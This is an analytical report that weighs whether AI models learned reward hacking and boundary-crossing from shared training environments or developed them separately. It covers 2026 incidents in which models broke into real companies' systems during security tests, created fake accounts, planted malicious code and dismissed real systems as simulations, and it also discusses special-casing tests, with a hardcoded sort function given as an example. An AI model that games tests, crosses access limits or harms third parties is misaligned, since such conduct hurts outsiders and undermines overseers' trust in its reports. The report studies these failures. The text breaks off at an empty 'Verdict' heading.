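The benchmark's author argues that one company's peculiar training can hardly explain a pattern found at all four developers. That is a fair argument against a cause confined to one company. But if all four had bought the same hackable environments, the models with more RL would probably also have trained on them more, and the table would look the same. The table therefore does little to separate convergent pressure from a common cause. The Anthropic pair is weaker evidence still, because the model with the higher rate, Claude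 3.7 Sonnet, is the older one. Anthropic has been building tools to catch reward hacking since then, so better environments could explain its successor's lower rate.

Comparing two of the experiments described above comes closer to a direct test. GPT-OSS-120b learned to hack both in Golechha and colleagues' contest problems and in the coding environments of the group that used neither hints nor documents. Different teams built the two sets of environments, and both sets rewarded passing tests, so convergent pressure predicts this result. But there are only two sets, the teams had discussed the work with each other, and both teams had included hackable tasks on purpose.

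The comparison also shows that a model may not learn to hack even when the environment has a loophole and the objective is similar. GPT-OSS-120b found loopholes unaided in the second group's environments, but in Golechha and colleagues' environments it failed to learn hacking without hints in the prompt, even after training on documents that described the loopholes. RL can reward a shortcut only after the model finds it, so separately built environments would produce the same fault most reliably if their shortcuts were easy to find.

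A stronger test would use environments that different companies built for ordinary training and that contain accidental loopholes. Anthropic could do part of this with its existing 80 environments. If several teams or vendors built them, Anthropic could train a separate copy of the model on each builder's environments and compare the copies. It would first have to check for software the environments share, because a bug in Anthropic's own training system could affect all of them.

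### From a possible cause to the actual one

In a simulation, Hacker-Opus reproduced parts of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the website Hugging Face in 2026. This makes reward hacking in training a plausible cause of the real attack. But Hacker-Opus learned from Anthropic's environments, so the experiment doesn't show what OpenAI's environments rewarded. Anthropic doesn't believe reward hacking in training was the only cause of its own incidents or those at other companies.

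By a rough calculation, a successful addition experiment is only weak evidence for a common cause. Suppose a vendor's environment has a 0.9 chance of teaching a clean model the fault if that environment is the common cause, and a 0.6 chance under convergent pressure, because most hackable coding environments would teach something similar. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which moves even odds to only 60% for a common cause. Now suppose that three developers each repair the environment and retrain, and the fault shrinks at all three. If the probability of that result is 0.7 under a common cause and 0.02 under convergent pressure, the ratio is 35, which moves even odds to 97%.

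These numbers are invented, but their order of magnitude is reasonable. Once an experiment has shown that an item can cause the fault, repeating it on more clean models adds little evidence that a particular developer's supplier was responsible. Checking that developer's own training records is more useful. A removal run could then start from a saved checkpoint instead of from the beginning, much as Anthropic rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training.

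### The search for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning

Even a developer with complete access to its training data may fail to find a cause. After one of its 2026 security incidents, Anthropic tried to find out why Claude Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing. During the incident, the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't.

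Anthropic first checked how long the problem had existed. It built 12 simulated scenarios that tempted models to reason this way and ran each one five times on production models going back to Claude 4. An AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most of the older models did worse, averaging about 4.5 to 5.9, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. The problem therefore predated Mythos 5 and had been declining, even though Anthropic had not been tracking it closely.

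The company then searched the RL records. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in RL and 2.0% late. In the most common form, the model recognized that it was breaking an instruction but reasoned that the tests wouldn't cover this. Anthropic also looked for episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes and were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In those tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late.

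Anthropic found no single root cause. Rates of the behavior had not risen over training, so it concluded that its environments did not appear to reward the behavior consistently. It also found that adding training environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries reduced the behavior.

The falling rates are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that gets better at its tasks gets stuck less often, so it has fewer occasions to argue its way around a rule, but it could be just as likely to do so when stuck, or even more likely. Comparing early and late checkpoints on the same impossible tasks would separate a change in this tendency from a change in how often the model gets stuck. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 with its 12 scenarios, and the models' scores fell or stayed low. For Mythos 5, a checkpoint from midway through RL averaged about 5.2, and the final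 model averaged about 4.1. This supports Anthropic's view that the later part of RL did not make the problem worse, though it doesn't cover the earlier part.

In Countdown-Code, cheating in only 1.2% of the worked examples was enough to redirect later training. The simulation excuses in Mythos 5's training were about 50 times rarer, and they appeared in attempts during RL rather than in examples for the model to copy, so their effect may have been negligible. Anthropic could test this by repairing the flawed computer-use tasks and retraining from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them.

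The search may also have been for the cause of the wrong trait. Older models scored worse on biased reasoning, but in a simulated security exercise Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other models. Biased reasoning alone, at least as the 12 scenarios measure it, can't explain that difference. Anthropic separately identified recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and this may have had a separate cause.

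A failed search makes a single cause less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a search this thorough would find a single cause 60% of the time if there were one. The search would then fail 40% of the time if a single cause exists and every time if it doesn't, so a failure would lower a 50% probability of a single cause to 29%. Finding several causes within one company also wouldn't establish convergent pressure between companies. One of those causes could be an environment that other developers also bought, and an investigator would learn this only by searching those developers' training records too.

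## Break-ins during tests run by one vendor in 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all entered real organizations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic searched for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning because of what the model had done in one of Irregular's tests.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from a machine on a simulated network. According to the models' instructions, they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

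### The vendor's account

In August 2026, after three of the developers had disclosed break-ins, a spokesperson for Irregular told Martin (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026) that the three cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that no issues were currently open. The spokesperson denied that any model had escaped a sandbox and declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then attributed all four developers' breaches to the same issue, according to Constantin (*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

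The developers' statements are consistent with this. In a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, and a Meta spokesperson said much the same. Irregular's own admission is better evidence, because developers have an interest in blaming their supplier.

Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environment had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the open connection passes the correction test for those incidents.

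The error seems to have lasted for months. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Fortune (2026) puts the earliest of Anthropic's first three in April, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. The model in the January incident reached the internet by the same route that another Claude model used months later, which is further evidence of a single defect.

Some break-ins from that summer don't belong in this group. An article republished by EDRM (2026) argues against reading the incidents at four developers as one repeated failure. But its four cases include OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an incident at Moonshot AI involving an overly permissive list of allowed connections, which it doesn't trace to Irregular's error. So whether the incidents share a cause depends on which ones the investigator groups together.

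### Four Claude models on the same open connection

The connection gave every model the same opportunity but didn't determine what they did with it. The evidence is most detailed for Anthropic's models, because the company published a long analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on September 9, 2026. It covers four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. One incident consisted of four runs of the same test, so there were seven runs in all.

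| Model | What happened before it attacked outsiders | How it described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It left the intended environment early on | Part of a simulated internet | Time ran out while it prepared another attack |
| Internal research model | Its target machine shut down automatically | Part of a replica, until it recognized a real company | It stopped the attack |
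| Opus 4.7 | It failed to find the flag on the intended target | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after getting stuck. Gui's coding models also began searching for leaked answers when an honest repair stalled. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command, and the model tried seven more times. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with an approved way to end the task. From shortly after its target shut down, the model used that option every time. Part of the trigger was therefore a task that the model could neither complete nor leave.

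Anthropic used such replays to find out what each model was responding to. It restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed some of the evidence, and recorded what the model did next. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record that showed the company was a genuine, long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read from the system without changing anything. A stronger note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

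The internal research model, by contrast, always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when the company's name was fictitious. Training models to recognize real systems might therefore have helped with this model, but not with Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real. Even within one company, the seven runs did not all result from the same fault.

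The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model had recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A developer's report that its model stopped in one run is therefore weak evidence that the model usually would.

Anthropic also placed nine of its models at the decisive points in three of the transcripts. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, it declined to proceed in about 23% of replays, whereas Opus 5 always declined. But at the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. A model's restraint in one situation doesn't reliably predict its restraint in another, as Roth and colleagues also found with their text games. The replays covered only one turn, and most of the models were continuing a history that another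 model had written, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how each model would behave from the start.

### What the models believed

When Anthropic first disclosed three incidents on July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures. Claude had regularly called the real internet a simulation, and Anthropic thought the model believed this. If it did, the false statement about internet access misled the models, and the faulty test explains why they broke in as well as how they were able to.

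Anthropic has since changed its mind and now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let the model continue. Anthropic also thinks it relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown, without the surrounding context, each output that the model had received during the incident. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions and described the outputs as simulated in 72%. This suggests a bias toward reading outputs as simulated, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. The copies answered a direct question, and nobody had told them that they were in an exercise without internet access. A model that has been told this has some reason to treat realistic details as part of the simulation.

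The replays are harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic added evidence that the site Mythos 5 was using was real, at the point where the model committed to publishing a malicious software package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the site might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it believed the site was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Only an unambiguous statement that the site was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

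The model's recent actions also affected whether it stopped. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it considers its attempts to read the model's internal activity inconclusive. Stronger evidence changed what the model said but not what it did, which matters more for choosing a fix than whether it was lying.

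When asked at various points during the attack, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, so it probably did not mistake the attack for a simulation. It said 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system, but when Anthropic asked who had authorized it, it always admitted that it had no authorization. It had assumed permission because it could reach the company from the exercise network and because the company's name was almost identical to that of the fictional target.

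That resemblance may have been a second shared defect. OpenAI reported that one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. If both models were attempting the same challenge, Irregular's choice of name contributed to their similar behavior. Opus 4.7 also found user accounts in the real company's system that looked like leftovers from a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created them. Those instances could have been other runs of Claude, so the accounts don't show whether OpenAI's model had the same target.

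### Repeating the situation in simulations

To see whether the behavior depended on Irregular's tests, Anthropic built its own simulations of similar situations. An AI model acting as an auditor gave Claude a misconfigured security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Mythos 5's 82% rate of severe harm comes from this exercise, in which the rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

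Anthropic reports 150 runs. If each model had that many, the margins of error are about six or seven percentage points. The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is then far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two newer models could be.

The absolute rates are much less certain. The auditor was trying to draw out misbehavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often models face such impossible tasks in ordinary use. Even with better sampling, the rates would be hard to interpret, because in every harmful run the model correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. A model that behaves recklessly when it has correctly identified a simulation might be more careful with real people. The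 break-ins show that Mythos 5 can also mistake a real situation for a fake one, but it isn't known how often the newer models would.

Another simulation used ordinary software and data tasks instead of cybersecurity ones, and a model couldn't finish them without going beyond the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. This discrepancy is another reason not to rely on an exact ranking of the models.

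Neither simulation used Irregular's environment. Claude models are therefore willing to cross a boundary without it, although Irregular's error gave them real targets.

### Two cases without Irregular

The first case for comparison came from OpenAI's models in July. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's disclosure, several of them broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and then reached Hugging Face's production systems. Irregular's error played no part in this, because the models got out by exploiting the vulnerability rather than by using a connection left open by mistake.

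The attack may reflect a different propensity from the one behind the Irregular incidents. In the simulation where Hacker-Opus reproduced parts of the attack, Mythos 5 never targeted Hugging Face. But under that simulation's instructions, exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count, while the prompts in Anthropic's four real incidents never defined which systems were in scope. The clearer instructions may partly explain Mythos 5's restraint.

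The second comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release. It ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, this time with intentional internet access. UK AISI found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

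Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attempted the challenge 43 times and accounted for nine of the 10 runs that went wrong. Its failure rate was therefore 21%, compared with one in 79 for all the other models. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, the chance that at least nine of the 10 would be Mythos 5's is about 1 in 3,000. All the models had the same challenge and the same open internet, so the difference must lie mostly in the models or in how the testers ran them.

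A raw count of incidents can also be misleading. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 test runs had compromised real systems, or about one in 23,500. But a model that solves its exercise has no reason to look elsewhere, and it's unclear from the count how many runs combined an open connection with a model that was stuck. UK AISI's figure comes from a single challenge on which Mythos 5's first methods had failed, and the model went after outsiders in about one in five attempts.

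UK AISI then investigated how Mythos 5 had justified its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked after about four such edits, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued attacking in every sample. When they also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

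Anthropic's own replays of the same incident appear to conflict with this, probably because of a difference in timing. A warning about real people, inserted before the attack, cut the share of runs in which Mythos 5 began it from 83% to 13%. Järviniemi and colleagues made their edits later, when the model was already about to submit its code. Once the attack was under way, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave up in only 2% of replays, and in 5% after explicit evidence that the developers were real.

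Timing may also account for a difference between models, because a model that rarely starts such an attack can still continue one that is already in its notes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. In the UK AISI experiments, however, six of the seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people.

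The result for OpenAI's models depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not for the OpenAI models. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also said more often that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain why it didn't attack.

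### Whether the developers' models learned this separately

In these two cases, models from at least two developers acted against real outsiders where Irregular's error played no part, so that error can't be the only cause of the misbehavior. The models may have learned to do this separately, since both companies train models to finish difficult tasks, and that alone could teach a model to treat obstacles and limits as problems to solve. But the companies could also have bought the same hackable environments, and UK AISI's tests provide little evidence for one explanation over the other.

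Mythos 5's unusually high rates probably stem from a training decision at Anthropic. The company trained two versions of the model, one with a few early environments that teach appropriate boundaries and one without them. It chose the second, which employees found much more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left those environments out. A later version that received a broader set of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Another developer could not have inherited this decision through a vendor, so it can't explain the conduct of OpenAI's models.

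### One supplier's error, or a fault in several models

Constantin sees the incidents mainly as a problem of managing suppliers, because they came from one misconfigured test environment. She argues that if four developers had independently lost control of their models, the main issue would be what the models can do. A model that behaves aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is doing the task it was given.

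A single error by the vendor explains why these incidents happened at four companies within months. Four separate losses of control would have been much more alarming than one error that reached four customers. The argument about the models' conduct is weaker, because it assumes they really believed their targets were part of the exercise. That fits OpenAI's account, in which its model mistook a real website for the fictional one, but it fits Mythos 5 poorly, since stronger evidence that its target was real didn't slow it down.

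Anthropic accepts that the configuration error was the immediate cause but says that it also exposed a failure in the models' alignment that its own pre-release tests had missed. The replays support this for Anthropic's models, and the Hugging Face attack and UK AISI's simulations of the incident support it for OpenAI's. Those simulations included no models from Meta or Google, so they can't show whether Muse Spark and Gemini share the fault or only trusted what they were told in the test.

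METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists sandbox escapes and fabricated results among them. This makes it less likely that only two developers have such problems. But the incidents are of several kinds, so they don't give a rate for any one behavior, and they can't show that Meta's and Google's models would have attacked a company they knew to be real.

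METR is also investigating the Claude incidents independently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported in September that the agreement for the investigation initially runs for eight weeks and that the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. It released a report on Anthropic on November 5, but that report covers the use of AI to speed up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the incident investigation.

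Anthropic says the agreement will give access to employees and a wide range of transcripts. METR has argued that investigators should also be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. That access could help METR test Anthropic's explanation for Mythos 5, but it wouldn't cover OpenAI's training.

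## Special-casing tests in coding tasks

The break-ins during Irregular's tests depended on a connection that nobody had meant to leave open. Special-casing needs no such accident, because a model can do it whenever it knows what the tests expect. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and three tests check the function on the lists [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9, 7, 8]. The model could submit this:

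```
def sort_list(items):
    if items == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if items == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    if items == [9, 7, 8]:
        return [7, 8, 9]
    return items
```

The function passes all three tests but doesn't sort. Given [2, 1], it returns [2, 1]. Current models can easily write a real sorting function, but they can use the same trick to pass tests for problems they can't solve.

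*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the nonprofit MIRI, reproduces some of the reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training. In one excerpt, a model noted that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. The model decided to skip the real work and report success whenever the input was empty.

### Why training rewards it

Suppose a developer uses the sorting task as an RL environment whose grader checks only the test results. Training then works as follows:

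1. The model makes many attempts. Most are honest, and a few return stored answers.
2. The grader runs the three tests on each attempt and gives 1 point if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. It doesn't examine the code, so a stored answer scores as well as a real solution.
3. Training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely.
4. The model's next attempts contain more of whatever passed.

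How much this favors special-casing depends on how often honest attempts pass. In the following invented example, a model attempts each of three tasks 100 times and special-cases the tests in five of the attempts at each task.

| Task | Honest attempts that pass | Special-cased attempts that pass | Special-cased share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 5% |
| Hard | 10 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 33% |
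| Impossible | 0 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

On the easy task, special-casing makes up about the same share of rewarded attempts as of all attempts, so training hardly changes how often the model does it. On the impossible task, special-casing is the only behavior that training reinforces. Dropping every task that the model always fails would not remove the impossible task, because the model passes it 5% of the time, which makes it look like a hard task worth keeping.

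A wrong test can make an ordinary task impossible. If someone mistyped the expected result for the third list as [7, 9, 8], every correct sorting function would fail, and the model could pass only by returning the mistyped answer for that list. The grader would then penalize honest work and reward the shortcut.

Hidden tests reduce the problem, since code that stores the answers for three lists fails on a fourth. But a capable model may find out what the hidden tests are. Rogero cites a METR report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A second safeguard is a grader that reads the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking and found that a language model judge was very good at recognizing clear cases, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

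### The record across developers

In February 2025, Anthropic described special-casing in the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, or changed the test to match its own output. This typically happened after several attempts at a general solution had failed. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

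A few months later, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported cheating by OpenAI's o3. The model cheated in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the difference may arise because models can see the scoring code in RE-Bench. METR also observed similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of these cases involved bugs in the scoring code, so they are closely related to special-casing but not exact examples of it.

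The models could apparently identify this behavior as something users didn't want, since they disavowed cheating strategies when METR asked about them. Instructions not to cheat still had little effect. In a table of METR's results that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. If METR ran each prompt about 20 times, as the round figures suggest, these differences could be due to chance.

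The timing fits a change in how developers trained their models. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers began encountering reward hacking as they turned to RL for complex tasks such as software development. By the end of 2025, the behavior had also appeared in comparisons of several developers' models on the same tasks. Gabor and colleagues observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behavior by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios. o3 had the highest rate of such behavior, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher rate than the later Claude Opus 4, but small changes to the prompts made a large difference.

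ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in October 2025, measures special-casing more directly. It consists of existing programming tasks whose tests were changed to contradict the task descriptions. A model that follows the description fails the tests, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate. The design has two limitations. Impossible tasks are unusually likely to trigger cheating, so the rates don't show how often a model cheats in ordinary work. And a programmer who finds this conflict might reasonably follow the tests, although a good one would tell the client.

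Anthropic ran a similar test before releasing Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that model's system card, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the impossible coding problems with no special instructions and 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts in each condition. If there were 40, the two models differed by only three attempts when given no special instructions, too few to show an improvement.

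It isn't clear that models cheat more as they become more capable, since the three studies Rogero lists have conflicting results. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, a test of long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheat less. Each exception is limited to one developer's models, which suggests that a developer's training choices can matter more than capability.

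One model's results can also differ widely between tests. Gui found that Claude Opus 4.8 almost never searched for leaked fixes. But when Cursor used an AI model to review 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro, the reviewer classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving a known solution instead of working it out.

### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

The most recent comparison comes from the AI security company Gray Swan (2026), which launched a public tracker of safety tests on December 1. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are some of the results:

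| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker's front page shows the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models. The news site Fakti.bg reports those for Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 5.

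The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, for at least 125 runs per model. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the exact order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some interest in good relations with them.

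On its front page, Gray Swan describes the test as measuring how often agents cheat to complete "ordinary tasks" and gives no separate figure for coding. At least some of the scenarios involve no special-casing. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The overall rates therefore measure a broad willingness to cheat or cross boundaries and may not predict how often agents special-case tests. Roth and colleagues found that one kind of hacking hardly predicted another in their text games.

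A test limited to coding would be more useful for this diagnosis. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the method of Roth and colleagues' games to Terminal Bench, a set of coding and command-line tasks. Efroni also released the records of the agents' runs, so an investigator could compare the methods that different developers' models use.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* also reports a wide spread on CheatBench, another broad test, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75% and Grok at 78%. In both tests, Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok, although the absolute rates differed widely between the tests.

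### The case for convergent pressure

Special-casing is very easy to discover, unlike the loopholes in Golechha and colleagues' contest problems that GPT-OSS models missed without hints. A model only has to read the test to find the expected value. Programmers also write functions that return fixed values for legitimate reasons, such as a temporary placeholder, so the technique was already in the public code that models train on and no vendor had to supply it.

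Small experiments confirm that separately made environments can teach cheating on tests. One of the Qwen models in Countdown-Code learned to cheat from RL alone, with no contaminated examples. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in hackable coding environments that another team had built, then tested it on ImpossibleBench. Its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on the programming-contest tasks, but only slightly on the repair tasks.

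Khursheed and colleagues also trained some copies of the model to follow a written constitution before RL, including a rule never to game an evaluation. After this training, the copies hacked less than the original model on simple one-question tasks, but they still learned to hack ImpossibleBench's coding tasks once RL rewarded it. Also rewarding adherence to the constitution during RL did not reduce the hacking. Companies that give their models quite different principles could therefore still end up with the same fault if their graders reward it.

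However, the researchers chose hackable environments on purpose, so these experiments don't show how often developers build them by accident. Anthropic's review flagged over 10% of the company's environments for various defects, which suggests that such accidents are not rare.

Reward hacking is also much older than language models. Rogero describes three earlier examples: a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race, a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge thought it had grasped the ball, and a simulated body that exploited a physics bug to slide instead of walking. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a collection of such cases as evidence that badly chosen objectives fail across many kinds of RL system, but they don't claim that all the failures share one cause.

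A similar failure can occur without RL. Rogero describes a program that was trained to recognize pneumonia in chest scans but learned to identify scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

The boat, claw and chest-scan examples are very unlikely to have shared a faulty environment, so they make it plausible that the same kind of failure arises independently when developers reward coding models for passing tests. They are weaker evidence about any particular pair of companies, because two developers could share a bad collection of tasks even if each would eventually have made the same mistake alone.

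The variety of the cheating is also modest evidence of separate origins. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* offered models several kinds of shortcut, such as skipping a check, inferring the answer from surrounding information, or tampering with the scoring functions. It found that hacking was widespread but that models hacked in different ways. If they had all learned to hack from one flawed environment, their methods would probably be more similar. The evidence is only modest because Countdown-Code showed that a model can learn one form of cheating and later use another.

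### The case for a common cause

Shared task collections are probably the best candidate for a common cause. If a popular collection of coding tasks contains tests that are wrong or too weak, every developer who trains on it without fixing those tests rewards special-casing on the same tasks.

Builders may also copy one another's graders. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines past cases of reward hacking in tests of AI agents and identifies eight recurring flaw patterns. Copying would produce such recurrence, but builders working separately can also make the same mistake. Copied grading code would count as a common cause, but the idea of rewarding a program for passing visible tests would not.

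Wang and colleagues also argue that reward hacking emerges spontaneously in frontier models that have not been overfitted to a benchmark. But these models have already been through RL, so they could have learned to reward hack in a shared environment rather than through convergent pressure.

Bought training environments could also explain the behavior, especially among newer developers that buy ready-made collections. The close timing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 fits this explanation too, because a supplier selling to both companies would have produced the same sequence. Distillation could have spread the habit further, as training on o4-mini's examples did in Countdown-Code.

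These routes are all realistic, but none of this evidence establishes that one of them caused special-casing at two particular developers. The case for a common cause would be much stronger if several companies' special-cased code shared a useless detail.

### What the spread in rates shows

Models in Gray Swan's test cheated at rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, so building a capable agent does not inevitably lead to a high rate of cheating. The rates also differ greatly within companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Differences in model size and the amount of RL may explain part of this variation, but a developer's own work on its graders and training could plausibly explain much of it.

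Convergent pressure and a common cause both predict a wide spread in how often models special-case tests. Under convergent pressure, the spread could arise because developers seem able to solve the problem separately. Under a common cause, some developers may have noticed a flawed collection of training data early and repaired or dropped it while others kept training on it, and a new model may have used less of it than an older one. If the two explanations make such a spread about equally likely, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the spread is little evidence for either.

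The dates of the improvements would be more informative. If several developers' rates fell soon after a vendor corrected one product, that would favor a common cause. If the rates fell at unrelated times, each after the company changed its own graders, that would favor convergent pressure.

Gray Swan publishes its results separately for each environment, which could also help a little. An investigator could check whether Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat in the same environments, and whether other developers' models cheat there too.

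### Verdict

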